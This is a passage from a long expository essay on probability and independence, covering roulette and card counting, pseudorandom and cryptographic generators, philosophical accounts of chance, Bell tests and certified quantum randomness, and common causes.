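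A tilted table could explain some of the difference. The critical speed is then higher on one side of the rim than on the other, so a slowing ball tends to drop in the same region from spin to spin. Schneier (2023), in *Gaining an Advantage in Roulette*, quotes a report that calls this region a "drop zone". The player then only has to work out where the wheel will be when the ball drops. Small and Tse confirm that a tilt of 0.2° is more than enough. They say Thorp found that about a third of Las Vegas wheels were tilted this much, and that his 44% return was for those wheels, as was a 15% return without a computer. Thorp himself, however, presents the 44% as the laboratory result and says that tilt could improve on it.

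Stories about casino wins are harder to assess. Small and Tse mention three gamblers who won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London in 2004, supposedly with a laser scanner and mobile phones. Gruber (2023) quotes the journalist Kit Chellel, who spent six months investigating professional roulette players and concluded that the gamblers had not used a laser, but that it is possible to beat roulette.

Timing the ball with a stopwatch doesn't make successive spins dependent. The player measures the ball that is circling now, and neither the last number nor the last ball's speed improves the prediction. A bystander who sees only the results can treat them as i.i.d. The player assigns different probabilities to each spin, but given the measurements, the spins are still independent.

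### Counting cards

With cards, earlier results do help. The probability that the first two cards from a shuffled deck are both aces is

4/52 × 3/51 = 1/221.

If the two draws were independent, the probability of drawing two aces would be 4/52 × 4/52, or 1/169, which is 31% too high. Ethier and Hoppe (2019), in *Teaching a University Course on the Mathematics of Gambling*, explain why the second factor is 3/51. Once an ace has been drawn, the second card is the first card from a deck of 51 that contains three aces. They found a textbook that multiplies 4/52 by 3/51 even though it states the multiplication rule only for independent experiments, and these draws are dependent.

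To somebody who hasn't seen the first card, the second has the same probability of being an ace as the first, 4/52 or 7.7%. The draws are identically distributed but not independent, because seeing that the first card is an ace lowers the probability that the second is an ace to 5.9%, and seeing any other card raises it to 7.8%.

A casino that deals several rounds of blackjack before reshuffling lets its customers use this. In 1961 Thorp, in *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One*, asked whether a player could have an advantage in casino games that "are not repeated independent trials". He had a computer work out the best way to play against various incomplete decks. With a full deck, the player loses 0.21% of the stake on average. With no aces left, the loss is 2.72%. With no fives left, the player gains 3.29%. (A dealer must go on drawing cards up to a total of 16, and a five turns any total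 from 12 to 16 into a good hand.)

The simplest winning strategy is to bet the minimum until all four fives have gone, and then to bet heavily because the remaining cards favour the player. The fives are gone in only 3.5% to 10% of deals. If they are gone in five deals out of 100, somebody who always bets $1 loses about 20 cents on the other 95 deals and wins back about 16 cents on those five, for a small loss overall. Somebody who raises the bet to $100 on those five deals wins more than $16 on them.

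Thorp also found a better strategy, based on the proportion of cards worth ten, that gives the player an advantage almost half the time. The counter still usually can't tell which card is coming next, because a count describes what is left in the deck but not its order. The player's advantage exceeds 4% only about a tenth of the time, and it exceeds 86% between one time in 5,000 and one in 10,000.

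Unlike a deck with its fives missing, a sound roulette wheel has all 37 pockets on every spin, so each bet loses an average of 1/37 of the stake, whatever came up before. Gamblers who double the stake after a loss, or wait for five reds and then bet on black, still lose an average of 1/37 of the total amount they stake, because they can't use past results to find a spin with better odds.

Past results do matter if the wheel has a defect, but detecting one takes many spins. Ethier and Hoppe give a test for whether the most frequent number on an American wheel is worth betting on. In 10,000 spins of a fair wheel, each number should come up about 263 times. The most frequent number must come up more than about 327 times before a player can rule out luck at the usual 5% level.

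*Bunching of numbers in a non-ideal roulette* (2016) is far more optimistic. It reports steady profits at three tables in Southampton from betting on the last 12 or 17 numbers to come up, and suggests that 100 or 200 spins are enough to test whether a wheel is suitable. But a player who bets on 12 numbers at a perfect wheel has about a two in five chance of being ahead after 200 spins, so a trial that short can't show whether a profit came from a faulty wheel or from luck.

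### Generators that follow a rule

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to the previous number. *Random-Number Generators*, a set of lecture slides on simulation, gives a small example in which the rule is to multiply the current number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. Starting from 7, the calculation is 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The sequence begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, returns to 7 after 16 steps and then repeats.

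Every number from 0 to 15 appears exactly once per cycle, so the sequence would pass a test that only counted how often each number occurs. But anyone who knows the rule and the current number can work out all the rest. Even without the rule, an attentive gambler would notice that odd and even numbers alternate. And as with cards dealt from a deck, a number that has just appeared can't appear again until all the others have.

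Generators for simulation use the same kind of rule with much larger numbers, often with a divisor of about two billion. Their predictability is useful because users can repeat a run exactly to find a programming error, or compare two factory designs using the same series of simulated breakdowns. The numbers still need to behave like independent draws in the calculation at hand.

A badly chosen rule can fail even at that, as the notorious generator RANDU did. It multiplied the previous number by 65,539 and kept the remainder after dividing by 2³¹. Since 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, each number equals six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, apart from a multiple of 2³¹. If you plot successive triples as points in a cube, they all lie on 15 parallel planes. The three coins in Sonin's example had much the same problem, since any two looked independent but together determined the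 third.

Statistical tests check for patterns like these, for example by counting how often each value or pair of values occurs, or how long the numbers keep rising. A generator passes if the output tested shows none of these patterns, but someone may still be able to predict it in another way.

An exercise from UMBC, a university in Maryland, shows how little an attacker needs. A generator of the same type, with unknown constants, produces

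16, 55, 172, 11, 40, 127, 132, 147, 192, 71, 220.

Subtracting each number from the next removes the constant that the rule adds, so each difference should be the multiplier times the previous difference, apart from multiples of the divisor. The first two differences are 39 and 117, which suggests a multiplier of 3. The third should then be 351, but it is −161, which is 512 less, so the divisor must divide 512. A difference of 87 should lead to 261 but leads to 5, which is 256 less, so the divisor must also divide 256. It must be greater than 220, so it is 256. Since 3 × 16 = 48 and the second number is 55, the rule adds 7. The next number will be 155.

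Saarinen's *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* makes the same point about a widely used set of 15 tests from the US standards agency NIST. The document describing the tests includes several example generators, which pass them although most are insecure. One compares the previous bit with the bit 127 places back and outputs 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. It takes 2¹²⁷ − 1 steps to repeat itself, but anyone who records 127 consecutive bits can calculate every later one. Another squares a 512-bit number, divides by a prime and outputs the whole remainder, so anyone who sees one output can repeat the calculation to get the next.

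A good algorithm can also pass the tests when its output is predictable. Saarinen points out that the output of a standard encryption algorithm passes even if the program has no secret starting value, or seed. Without a secret seed, anybody can run the same program and get the same numbers.

NIST had warned in the same document that statistical testing can't replace cryptanalysis, the attempt to break a system by studying how it works. It has since decided to revise the document and says that in the new version it will reject the use of the tests to assess cryptographic generators. Riesinger and Fuß (2025) also found imprecise constants in the tests and bugs in the official software.

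### What a cryptographic generator adds

A cryptographic generator still follows a fixed rule, and its designers assume that an attacker knows the rule, so they rely on keeping the internal state secret. The seed has to come from something an attacker can't guess, such as electrical noise or a quantum device. The state has to be too large to find by trying every possibility, and working it out from the output must take more computing than is feasible. Saarinen says designers usually try to prove this by showing that anybody who could break the generator could also break a well-studied encryption algorithm.

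The Blum–Blum–Shub generator shows how such an argument works. It uses a number m, the product of two large secret primes. At each step it squares its current value, keeps the remainder after dividing by m, and reveals only whether the result is odd or even. According to *Random-Number Generators*, finding a pattern in these bits is as hard as factoring m. The slides suggest primes of about 40 digits, but an ordinary computer can now factor a product of that size, so the method now needs much larger ones. Saarinen objects to using the method at all in systems that must resist quantum computers, which could factor m quickly.

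Even the bits from a good cryptographic generator are not strictly independent. A generator that expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different outputs, whereas a million independent fair bits could form any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely sequences. The generator can therefore never produce almost all of those sequences. Anyone who has the seed can work out every bit in advance, but nobody without it should be able to detect the dependence in a reasonable time, so an outsider with limited computing power can safely treat the bits as independent.

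### Which information may a gambling system use?

In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises made the failure of gambling systems part of the definition of a random sequence. He required the frequency of each result to approach a limit. He also required the limit to be the same among the results a gambler bets on, if the gambler uses a rule to decide whether to bet before each result is known. The sequence 010101… meets the first requirement but not the second, because a gambler who bets only on the even-numbered places sees only ones.

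*Rational roulette* suggests that betting systems might be useful as tests for departures from randomness. Conversely, each statistical test of a random number generator checks for a pattern that a gambler might exploit. A generator that passes 15 of these tests has been checked against 15 kinds of betting system, but not against the many others.

No sequence can withstand every betting system. Any sequence of zeros and ones has some list of the places where the ones occur, and a gambler who happened to bet on exactly those places would never lose. If every such list counted as a system, only a sequence with a single repeated result could be random. Von Mises never fully settled which rules to allow. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing only those that a computer could carry out, using the results so far. The Champernowne sequence doesn't count as random under this definition,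 because a program can calculate its next digit. Neither does the endless output of any generator that runs on a fixed rule and seed, since a gambler's program could contain both. Cryptographers require only that no system work for a gambler who lacks the seed and has a realistic amount of time.

Church's gambler sees only past results. The numbers from a sound roulette wheel can be perfectly random to such a gambler, but this doesn't rule out prediction by somebody who times the ball with a stopwatch, because the list of past numbers doesn't include the ball's speed. A card counter, by contrast, uses only past results. Blackjack is still not a counterexample to von Mises's requirement, because cards from a shrinking deck don't meet it, although Thorp lists von Mises among the writers who had implied that no strategy could beat the standard casino games.

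Casinos can limit what customers know when they bet. They can refuse bets once the ball is moving, which Thorp calls a perfect countermeasure, or shuffle the deck after every hand. In 1985, Nevada banned devices for predicting outcomes or keeping track of cards, though players could still count cards in their heads.

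## Whether any outcome is random in itself

A roulette player with a stopwatch and a bystander without one assign different probabilities to the same spin, and both can be reasoning correctly. Philosophers have defended four main answers to whether the spin also has a probability of its own. Two questions about a coin toss determined by physics help distinguish these answers: why about half of all tosses land heads, and what the chance of heads is for Carla, who has measured the launch.

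### Probability as ignorance

The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that probabilities describe somebody's information, and called it a "mind projection fallacy" to treat them as properties of objects such as coins. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti wrote that probability does not exist. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, defends Jaynes's view with the example of a coin that you know is biased, but you don't know which way. You should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because you have no reason to favour either side. But a biased coin's own tendency to land heads can't be 1/2, so that number must describe your information.

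Yudkowsky's other example uses four cards, the aces and twos of hearts and spades. Somebody draws two of them. If you ask whether they hold at least one ace and they say yes, five of the six possible hands remain, and the probability of two aces is 1/5. If you instead ask whether they hold the ace of spades and they say yes, three hands remain, and the probability is 1/3. The person might be holding the same two cards in both cases.

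Someone who believes in chance can accept all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished in 1945 between probability as a matter of evidence and probability as a physical quantity, and thought that science needed both. Yudkowsky's examples show that some probabilities are a matter of evidence, but not that all of them are.

Frequencies are harder for this view to explain. Ben gave heads a probability of 3/4 because he couldn't tell whether his coin was fair or two-headed. That was right given his information, but his coin will land heads either about half the time or every time. Ann's 1/2 does match how often her coin lands heads. If both numbers only express ignorance, something else has to explain why only hers matches a frequency.

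Jaynes's answer, summarised in a reader's comment under *Probability is in the Mind*, does explain the frequencies, using the same picture of thin strips as Keller's model. But it relies on facts about coins and hands that would hold even if nobody were ignorant of anything. De Finetti showed that people who think the order of the tosses is irrelevant (a judgement called exchangeability) will come to expect future frequencies like the past ones. This explains their forecast but not the coin's behaviour.

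On this view, Carla's probability is 0 or 1, Ann's is 1/2, and there is no further fact about which of them is correct.

### Chance only where the past leaves the outcome open

The philosopher David Lewis thought that a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anybody believes and whether or not any similar atom exists. He thought that any difficulty philosophers had in understanding such chances was no reason to deny them.

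Lewis pinned down what a chance is by what it should do to a reasonable person's beliefs. His Principal Principle says that

C(A given that the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

where C is a reasonable person's initial degree of belief and E is any admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. The results of earlier tosses are admissible, whereas a reliable prophecy of the next result is not. Lewis counted all facts about the past, and the laws of nature, as admissible.

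This rules out a chance of 1/2 for a determined coin. Suppose that the launch and the laws together imply heads. Carla knows both, so she must be certain of heads. But if the chance of heads were 1/2, the principle would require her to believe heads only to degree 1/2. She can't hold both degrees of belief, so the chance must be 1.

Jonathan Schaffer reached the same conclusion in 2007 from the connection between chance and possibility. If tails has some chance, there must be a possible world with the same past and laws in which the coin lands tails, but under determinism there is no such world.

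This view explains stable frequencies well for atoms. If every atom has the same chance of decaying and the decays are independent, the fraction that decays in a large sample is very likely to be close to that chance. But in a deterministic world, each coin toss has a chance of 0 or 1, so listing the chances only repeats the results. Lewis and Schaffer, like Jaynes, therefore need the physics of the launch to explain why half the tosses are heads. This is awkward because people learned the word "chance" from coins, dice and cards.

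### Chance at a coarser level of description

Strevens and others have tried to show that coin tosses can involve chance even if determinism is true. Christian List and Marcus Pivato, in *Emergent Chance* (2015), argue that whether the past determines an outcome depends on how finely you describe the past. The description "somebody tossed the coin in the usual way" fits an enormous number of launches, some of which give heads and others tails. Under that description, the same past can lead to either result, even though the exact speed and spin allow only one.

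This gives a reply to both arguments. Schaffer's requirement is met if "the same past" means the same past at the chance's own level. A measurement of the launch, like a prophecy, is inadmissible evidence about a chance at the level of ordinary tosses. Strevens can base the value of the chance on the strike ratio, which is the share of launches within any small range that give heads.

Choosing a level of description means choosing what to ignore, but the resulting chances are not simply measures of ignorance. Ann's 1/2 corresponds to a proportion of launches, and almost any smooth spread of launches would produce it, whereas nothing about Ben's coin corresponds to 3/4. This argument depends on the strips being thin. If a coin turns only twice, the frequency of heads depends on the habits of the person tossing it, and "an ordinary toss" no longer determines a single number.

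For Carla's toss, the chance of heads is 1/2 at the level of ordinary tosses and 0 or 1 at the level of launches. She should bet on the second figure, since it uses everything she knows. Lewis would say that if she is right to disregard the first figure, it doesn't play the role of a chance. But he and Strevens would agree about which launches give heads, how often heads comes up and how Carla should bet. In the case of coins, they disagree mostly about which of these facts should be called the chance.

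### Random for one predictor and not for another

Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, starts from the ways scientists use the word "random". They apply it to single events, short runs and processes that may be deterministic, and they use it in explanations. Biologists, for example, call mutations random because whether a mutation occurs does not depend on whether it would help the organism, even if the chemistry of copying DNA is deterministic.

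Von Mises defined a random sequence as one on which every betting system fails. This definition does badly by these standards because it applies only to infinite sequences. As Eagle points out, a sequence could satisfy it and still start with a run of ones lasting the whole life of the universe.

Eagle proposes instead that an event is random for a predictor when, given the theories available to that predictor, the available evidence does not change the event's probability. The event is then independent of everything the predictor can use. By this definition, heads is random for Ann but not for Carla.

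One of Eagle's examples is the statistician Ronald Fisher's tea-tasting experiment. A woman says she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. She gets eight cups, four of them with the milk first, and has to pick out those four. If she can't taste the difference and her choice is independent of the order, she has a 1 in 70 chance of picking all four correctly. The order has to be random for her, but the experimenters have a list of it, which they need to mark her answers.

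However, unpredictability doesn't explain stable frequencies. A sequence can be hard to predict while its share of heads drifts for years. Someone who accepts Eagle's definition still needs a physical reason why half of all tosses land heads.

So for coins, every view relies on the same physics, and Carla's instruments remove all the uncertainty. The dispute is more substantive if there are outcomes that no instrument could help to predict.

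### A test for hidden answers

Quantum mechanics appears to supply outcomes that are random in themselves. If an electron's spin has a definite value along one axis and a physicist measures it along a perpendicular axis, each of the two possible results has a probability of 1/2. In the orthodox theory, nothing about the electron before the measurement determines which result occurs. Someone who thinks probability is a measure of ignorance will suspect that a hidden state determines it.

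In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large class of such explanations using entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked even when the particles are far apart. Suppose a source sends one photon of an entangled pair to each of two experimenters, Alice and Bob. Each sets a polarising filter to one of two angles, chosen at random, and records whether the photon passes through. *Certified Random Number Generation using Quantum Computers* (2025) gives 0° and 45° as suitable angles for Alice, and 22.5° and 67.5° for Bob.

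For a suitable entangled pair, quantum mechanics gives the two photons a probability of cos²δ of doing the same thing, where δ is the angle between the filters. Count a trial as a success if the results match, except when Alice uses 0° and Bob 67.5°, where a success means that they differ:

| Alice's angle | Bob's angle | Success means | Quantum probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | same | 85.4% |
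| 45° | 22.5° | same | 85.4% |
| 45° | 67.5° | same | 85.4% |
| 0° | 67.5° | different | 85.4% |

Now suppose each photon leaves the source with a fixed answer for either angle it might meet. To succeed in the first three rows, Alice's answer at 0° must equal Bob's at 22.5°, which must equal Alice's at 45°, which must equal Bob's at 67.5°. But then Alice's answer at 0° equals Bob's at 67.5°, and the last row fails. Any list of answers therefore fails for at least one of the four combinations. If Alice and Bob use all four equally often, they can't succeed more than 75% of the time on average, whatever list each pair carries.

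That limit is a Bell inequality. Physicists usually state it using a quantity S, which equals eight times the success rate, minus four. Answers fixed in advance give at most S = 2, and quantum mechanics allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83. *Experimental randomness amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2026) reports S = 2.271 over 1.34 billion trials at ETH Zurich, which corresponds to a success rate of 78.4%.

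Private randomness in place of fixed answers wouldn't raise the photons' score above 75%. Answering randomly is equivalent to picking a list of fixed answers at random, and if every list scores at most 75%, so does their average.

### What the test assumes

Write λ for the particles' hidden state, a and b for the settings, and A and B for the results. The argument needs the product rule

P(A and B given λ, a, b) = P(A given λ, a) × P(B given λ, b).

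This is conditional independence, with the hidden state as the common cause of both results. It assumes that once you know the hidden state and the settings, learning Bob's result doesn't help you predict Alice's, and that Bob's setting makes no difference to her result. Together, these assumptions express the idea that nothing Bob does can affect Alice's photon faster than light.

The argument also needs

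P(λ given a, b) = P(λ),

which *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) calls measurement independence. It means that the settings are statistically unrelated to the hidden state. I.i.d. trials are not essential, since Kulikov and colleagues' analysis allows each trial to depend on earlier ones. Finally, each measurement must have a single result.

The experiments show that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. They rule out a hidden state that fixes each result locally and is unrelated to the settings, but they don't rule out every form of determinism. NIST went further in a 2025 announcement, declaring that scientists had proved Einstein wrong about whether God plays dice and that quantum mechanics is "inherently random".

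The best-known deterministic alternative is David Bohm's theory, published in 1952 and based on work by Louis de Broglie. In Bohm's theory, every particle has an exact position at all times. Its velocity depends on a guiding wave and, if the particles are entangled, on where all the others are at that moment. The starting positions and the wave determine every result. Because this dependence holds even between distant particles, Alice's choice of setting can affect Bob's result immediately, so the product rule fails.

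Bohm's theory gives the same predictions as orthodox quantum mechanics if the particles' starting positions are spread in the way the wave function specifies. The frequencies then come from deterministic motion plus a spread of initial conditions, as they do for a coin. Supporters of the theory have to justify that spread, just as Strevens had to justify a smooth spread of launches. But while someone could in principle measure a coin's launch and predict how it will land, nobody can learn the particles' positions precisely enough to beat the quantum probabilities as long as the spread holds. If somebody could, they could also use entangled particles to send messages faster than light.

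The many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett, is deterministic in another way. In it, the quantum state evolves by a fixed law and every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, so no measurement has a single result. Its supporters have to explain what it means for a result to have a probability of 85.4% when all results happen. One approach, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is to derive the probabilities from observers' subjective uncertainty, without any basic chances.

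The encyclopedia treats the success of quantum theory as some evidence for real chances, but its argument relies on collapse. Collapse is a change in the quantum state that happens by chance, either when somebody measures a particle or, in some theories, spontaneously. Physicists disagree about whether it occurs. Whether quantum outcomes are random in themselves therefore depends on which interpretation of quantum theory is correct, and Bell tests can't settle that.

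### Superdeterminism

Another option, superdeterminism, keeps determinism and the ban on faster-than-light influence but gives up measurement independence. The dependence it needs is surprisingly small. Suppose every pair of photons carries a list that fails for only one combination of angles, and all four kinds of list are equally common. If Alice and Bob choose the failing combination 14.6% of the time, rather than 25%, their success rate is 85.4%, as quantum mechanics predicts. Each combination can still come up equally often overall, so a record of the settings alone would look random.

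Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, reports a recent definition under which any theory that systematically violates measurement independence is superdeterministic. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) objects that this definition is too broad. Independence is symmetric, so a violation could mean either that the hidden state constrains the settings, which is superdeterminism, or that the later settings influence the earlier hidden state, which is a form of backward causation.

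The case for superdeterminism begins with relativity, which fits badly with instantaneous influences between distant particles. Also, if the world is deterministic, the experimenters' choices and the photons both result from the past, and their pasts overlap. The axioms of probability don't require the choices and the photons to be independent. According to *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025), some philosophers think that nobody can coherently deny their independence. The example with 14.6% shows that this view is too strong, because its probabilities are consistent even though the dependence may be implausible.

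Critics often say that superdeterminism abolishes free will, but *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) notes that this inference is open to dispute, and that one can reject measurement independence without accepting determinism. Free will also has little to do with most Bell tests, because a machine chooses the settings. Waegell argues that calling the settings free or independent means that the samples they select are representative.

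The stronger objection is that superdeterminism needs a conspiracy. Alice could choose her angle by tossing a coin, and Bob could take his from the digits of π or the last digit of a share price. In 2018 physicists set the angles using light that had left distant quasars billions of years earlier. The photons' hidden state would have to be related to all of these methods of choosing in just the right way.

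The coin's heads and tails strips are so thin that a rough connection between the photons and the strength of Alice's toss would have almost no effect on her setting. To have a larger effect, the connection would have to pick out the right strips and miss their neighbours. Bell thought that sensitive devices of this kind would produce settings random enough for his purposes, even in a deterministic world. *From statistical dependence* quotes his admission: "But I do not have a theorem about that."

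Superdeterminists can reply that the match between settings and hidden states needn't come from carefully arranged initial conditions, because a law of nature might forbid some combinations. But they then have to explain why randomisation works elsewhere. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random so that the assignment is independent of the patients' health. A tobacco company could dismiss any experiment on smoking by supposing a hidden dependence between assignment and health. The physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer answered in 2020 that a dependence in quantum measurements needn't carry over to drug trials or smoking experiments.

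That answer is consistent, but superdeterminists still need a theory that confines the dependence to quantum experiments and yields 85.4% there, rather than 80% or 100%. Until they have one that makes successful predictions of its own, measurement independence is the better-supported assumption, though nobody has proved it and no pattern in the settings alone could prove it.

### What certified randomness certifies

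If Alice's and Bob's settings are independent of the hidden state and no signal travels faster than light, a Bell test can both refute a theory and show that some results were unpredictable. Anyone who could predict both results for every choice of settings would have a list of ready answers, and such lists succeed at most 75% of the time. At a success rate of 78.4%, more than 13% of the trials must have had no such list, even if all of those trials succeeded. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017) used this reasoning to produce 256 bits that nobody could have predicted under any theory that meets both conditions.

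The certificate shows that the bits are unpredictable, and so random in Eagle's sense, for every predictor that the laws of physics allow. It does not show that they are random in Lewis's sense, because in Bohm's theory something does determine the bits, although nobody can find out what it is in time to predict them.

A generator could pass the tests that Saarinen criticised even if its output was easy to predict. A Bell test avoids this problem because it checks how the bits arose. The people running it needn't trust the maker of the quantum equipment, though they do have to trust some other things.

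NIST and the University of Colorado run a public service that has used this method to publish random numbers. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service measures entangled photons at two stations 110 metres apart. A minute of measurements gives 15 million trials, from which a computer extracts 512 bits. In its first 40 days the service succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and software errors caused most of the failures.

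Kavuri and colleagues assume that no signal travels faster than light, that the settings are independent of the experimental devices, that the timings and distances are accurate, and that the recording equipment is trustworthy and secure. The computer also needs a separate random string to turn the heavily biased raw results into evenly distributed bits. An outside service supplies this string, and the operators commit to the data before they can know the string. Several organisations keep linked records of every step so that none can secretly alter the numbers afterwards.

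A sceptic might object that the test's settings must already be random, so it only expands an existing supply of randomness. Kulikov and colleagues' experiment addresses this by starting from imperfectly random bits. It assumes only that an adversary who knows everything available beforehand, including all the earlier bits, can't guess the next one correctly more than 50.75% of the time.

Ordinary computing can't remove the bias from such bits because they aren't independent. Suppose each bit is 1 with a probability of 50.75%, and you replace each pair with a single bit that records whether the two match. If the two are independent, they match 50.01% of the time, so the bias nearly disappears. But if the second bit can depend on the first, the source can make them match 50.75% of the time, which leaves the bias unchanged. Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani proved in the 1980s that no other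 way of processing the bits does better.

A Bell test can, because a small bias in the settings helps ready-made answers only a little. With this much bias, a hidden state could avoid the failing combination often enough to raise the limit from 75% to about 75.7%, still well short of 78.4%. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner proposed the first method of this kind in 2012. According to *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), their method could work even if an adversary could guess the settings up to 55.8% of the time.

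Kulikov and colleagues used two superconducting circuits 30 metres apart and an inequality that allows for the bias. In about nine hours they turned 5.4 billion imperfect bits into 45,025,658 bits, with a failure probability of one in a trillion. If the source meets their assumption and the procedure doesn't fail, those bits are perfectly random. They must also assume that the source is isolated from the Bell test. An earlier version of the paper, *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024), lists the equipment they trust, including the generators that choose the settings, the devices that digitise the results, and the computer that processes them.

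Customers who rent a quantum computer over the internet can't check that its parts are far enough apart for a Bell test. *Certified Random Number Generation using Quantum Computers* explains that results from a single machine can violate a Bell inequality without certifying anything, because nothing stops the parts from communicating. Some researchers therefore rely on limits to an adversary's computing power. *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments* (2026) compares the role of these limits to that of distance in a Bell test.

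Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, sent randomly generated programs to a 56-qubit quantum computer, which returned one string of bits for each. A quantum computer that runs such a program produces some strings more often than others, in a pattern that depends on the program. The researchers later used supercomputers to check a sample of the strings against that pattern. The quantum computer took about 2.2 seconds per program, while Frontier, then the most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one. Someone using ordinary computers to produce predictable strings would therefore have been too slow to fake most of them.

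From 30,010 strings, or about 1.7 million bits, the researchers certified 71,313 bits of randomness. That figure assumes a cheat with four times the computing power of the Frontier supercomputer and no better way of simulating the programs than theirs. If the cheat had six times Frontier's power, by their calculation they could certify almost no randomness at the same level of security. They also considered only cheats who either run each program honestly or simulate it.

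In a later experiment, Liu, Niroula and colleagues withheld the last part of each program until the quantum computer was ready to measure (*Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, 2025). This left an adversary only about 30 milliseconds to simulate the result. Like the Zurich group, they could then start from imperfect random bits, but they did not need two separated devices. They still had to assume a limit on the adversary's computing power, but only while the experiment was running, so a faster simulation method found later would not compromise bits already generated.

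Liu, Niroula and colleagues also conclude from research on amplification that nature would have to be "superdeterministic" to rule out full randomness, because physicists can turn events that are even partly random into fully unpredictable ones. This is right if randomness means unpredictability. If it means that nothing fixes the outcome, Bohm's theory is a counterexample, because it is deterministic and Alice and Bob can still choose their settings independently of the particles.

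## What justifies treating separate events as independent

In 1933 Kolmogorov left open the problem of what makes it possible, in the translation that Sonin quotes, "to regard any given real events as independent". Physicists who certify random numbers with a Bell test have to assume that the measurement settings are independent of the particles, and they cannot prove this from any record of the settings. Insurers face the same difficulty when they assume that fires in different houses are independent.

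The product rule defines independence, but it often doesn't help determine whether two events are independent. To check the rule, you need the probability that both events happen, and people usually calculate that by assuming independence and multiplying the separate probabilities.

### Two dice in different states

In *Stochastic Unrelatedness, Couplings, and Contextuality*, Dzhafarov (2015) recalls a conversation about the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce's objection to Kolmogorov's theory. Suppose Luce rolls a die in Irvine, California, on Tuesday, and Dzhafarov rolls one in Lafayette, Indiana, on Friday. People first judge that the dice have nothing to do with each other, and therefore multiply the probabilities to get 1/36 for two sixes. Nobody decides that the rolls are independent by checking that figure. Luce thought this showed a flaw in Kolmogorov's theory, which he complained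 had made independence a "numerical accident". He wanted independence to be a basic relation between events.

Dzhafarov thinks that Luce's dice are neither independent nor dependent. If two people roll dice together, they can record the results in pairs and count the double sixes. Rolls made in different places on different days don't come in pairs, so the first roll in Irvine could equally be matched with the first roll in Lafayette or the tenth. Dzhafarov argues that the two dice have no joint probabilities until somebody chooses a way of pairing the rolls. One choice gives each of the 36 combinations a probability of 1/36, while another gives each of the six doubles a probability of 1/6 and every other combination zero. Both are equally consistent with the dice being fair.

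Dzhafarov is right that the separate probabilities don't determine the joint ones. But somebody who bets on both dice can't leave the joint probabilities undefined. Suppose a bet pairs Tuesday's roll with Friday's and pays a dollar if both are sixes. A bettor who assumed the two rolls always match would value it at about 17 cents, but if the bet were repeated every week with ordinary dice, it would pay less than 3 cents on average. The bettor needs a reason to prefer one set of joint probabilities to the other before there are any results to count.

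### Separate causes

Two events are usually treated as independent because neither affects the other and nothing affects both. In 1851 the French mathematician and philosopher Antoine-Augustin Cournot defined chance events as those produced when independent series of causes meet. Melas and Salis (2020), in *On the Nature of Coincidental Events*, discuss an example from the biologist Jacques Monod. Dr Brown is on the way to see a new patient while Mr Jones is mending a roof. Jones drops a hammer, which hits Brown and kills him. One series of causes explains why Brown was in the street and another explains why the hammer fell, but neither explains why the two met.

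Melas and Salis distinguish global independence, in which two causal series share no cause, even a remote one, from local independence, in which they may share a distant cause that doesn't explain their meeting. Global independence must be rare, because almost any two events on Earth have some shared history. Local independence may be enough to make Brown's death a coincidence, but it doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities of the two events.

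Suppose half of all days are dry, Jones mends roofs on every dry day and no others, and Brown walks to his patients on dry days and drives on wet ones. If Jones's being on a roof and Brown's being on foot were independent, they would coincide on a quarter of days, but they coincide on half. Ignoring the weather would therefore halve the estimated risk of Jones's hammer hitting Brown, even though the weather doesn't explain why the hammer landed where it did.

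A shared cause makes events dependent only if it varies. Gravity pulls on the hammer and the doctor every day, so learning what happened to one of them reveals nothing new about gravity. Weather does vary, and seeing Jones on a roof shows that the day is dry.

In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) states what he calls Reichenbach's Principle. If two quantities are correlated, which for Papineau just means that they aren't independent, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. The causes may be indirect. The principle implies that quantities with no causal link are independent, which is what people assume when they multiply their probabilities.

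The principle has exceptions, and Bell correlations may be one. A more ordinary exception, which Papineau takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, is that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen steadily since 1800. To simplify, suppose that both were low throughout the first half of that period and high throughout the second. In a year picked at random, each is high with probability 1/2. If they were independent, both would be high with probability 1/4, but the actual probability is 1/2. Yet nobody thinks that the sea affects the price of bread or that something else causes both to rise.

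Any two things that rise or fall over the same period will look related, whatever their causes. This dependence disappears for somebody who knows the year, provided that the fluctuations around the two trends are unconnected, so it is easy to handle once noticed.

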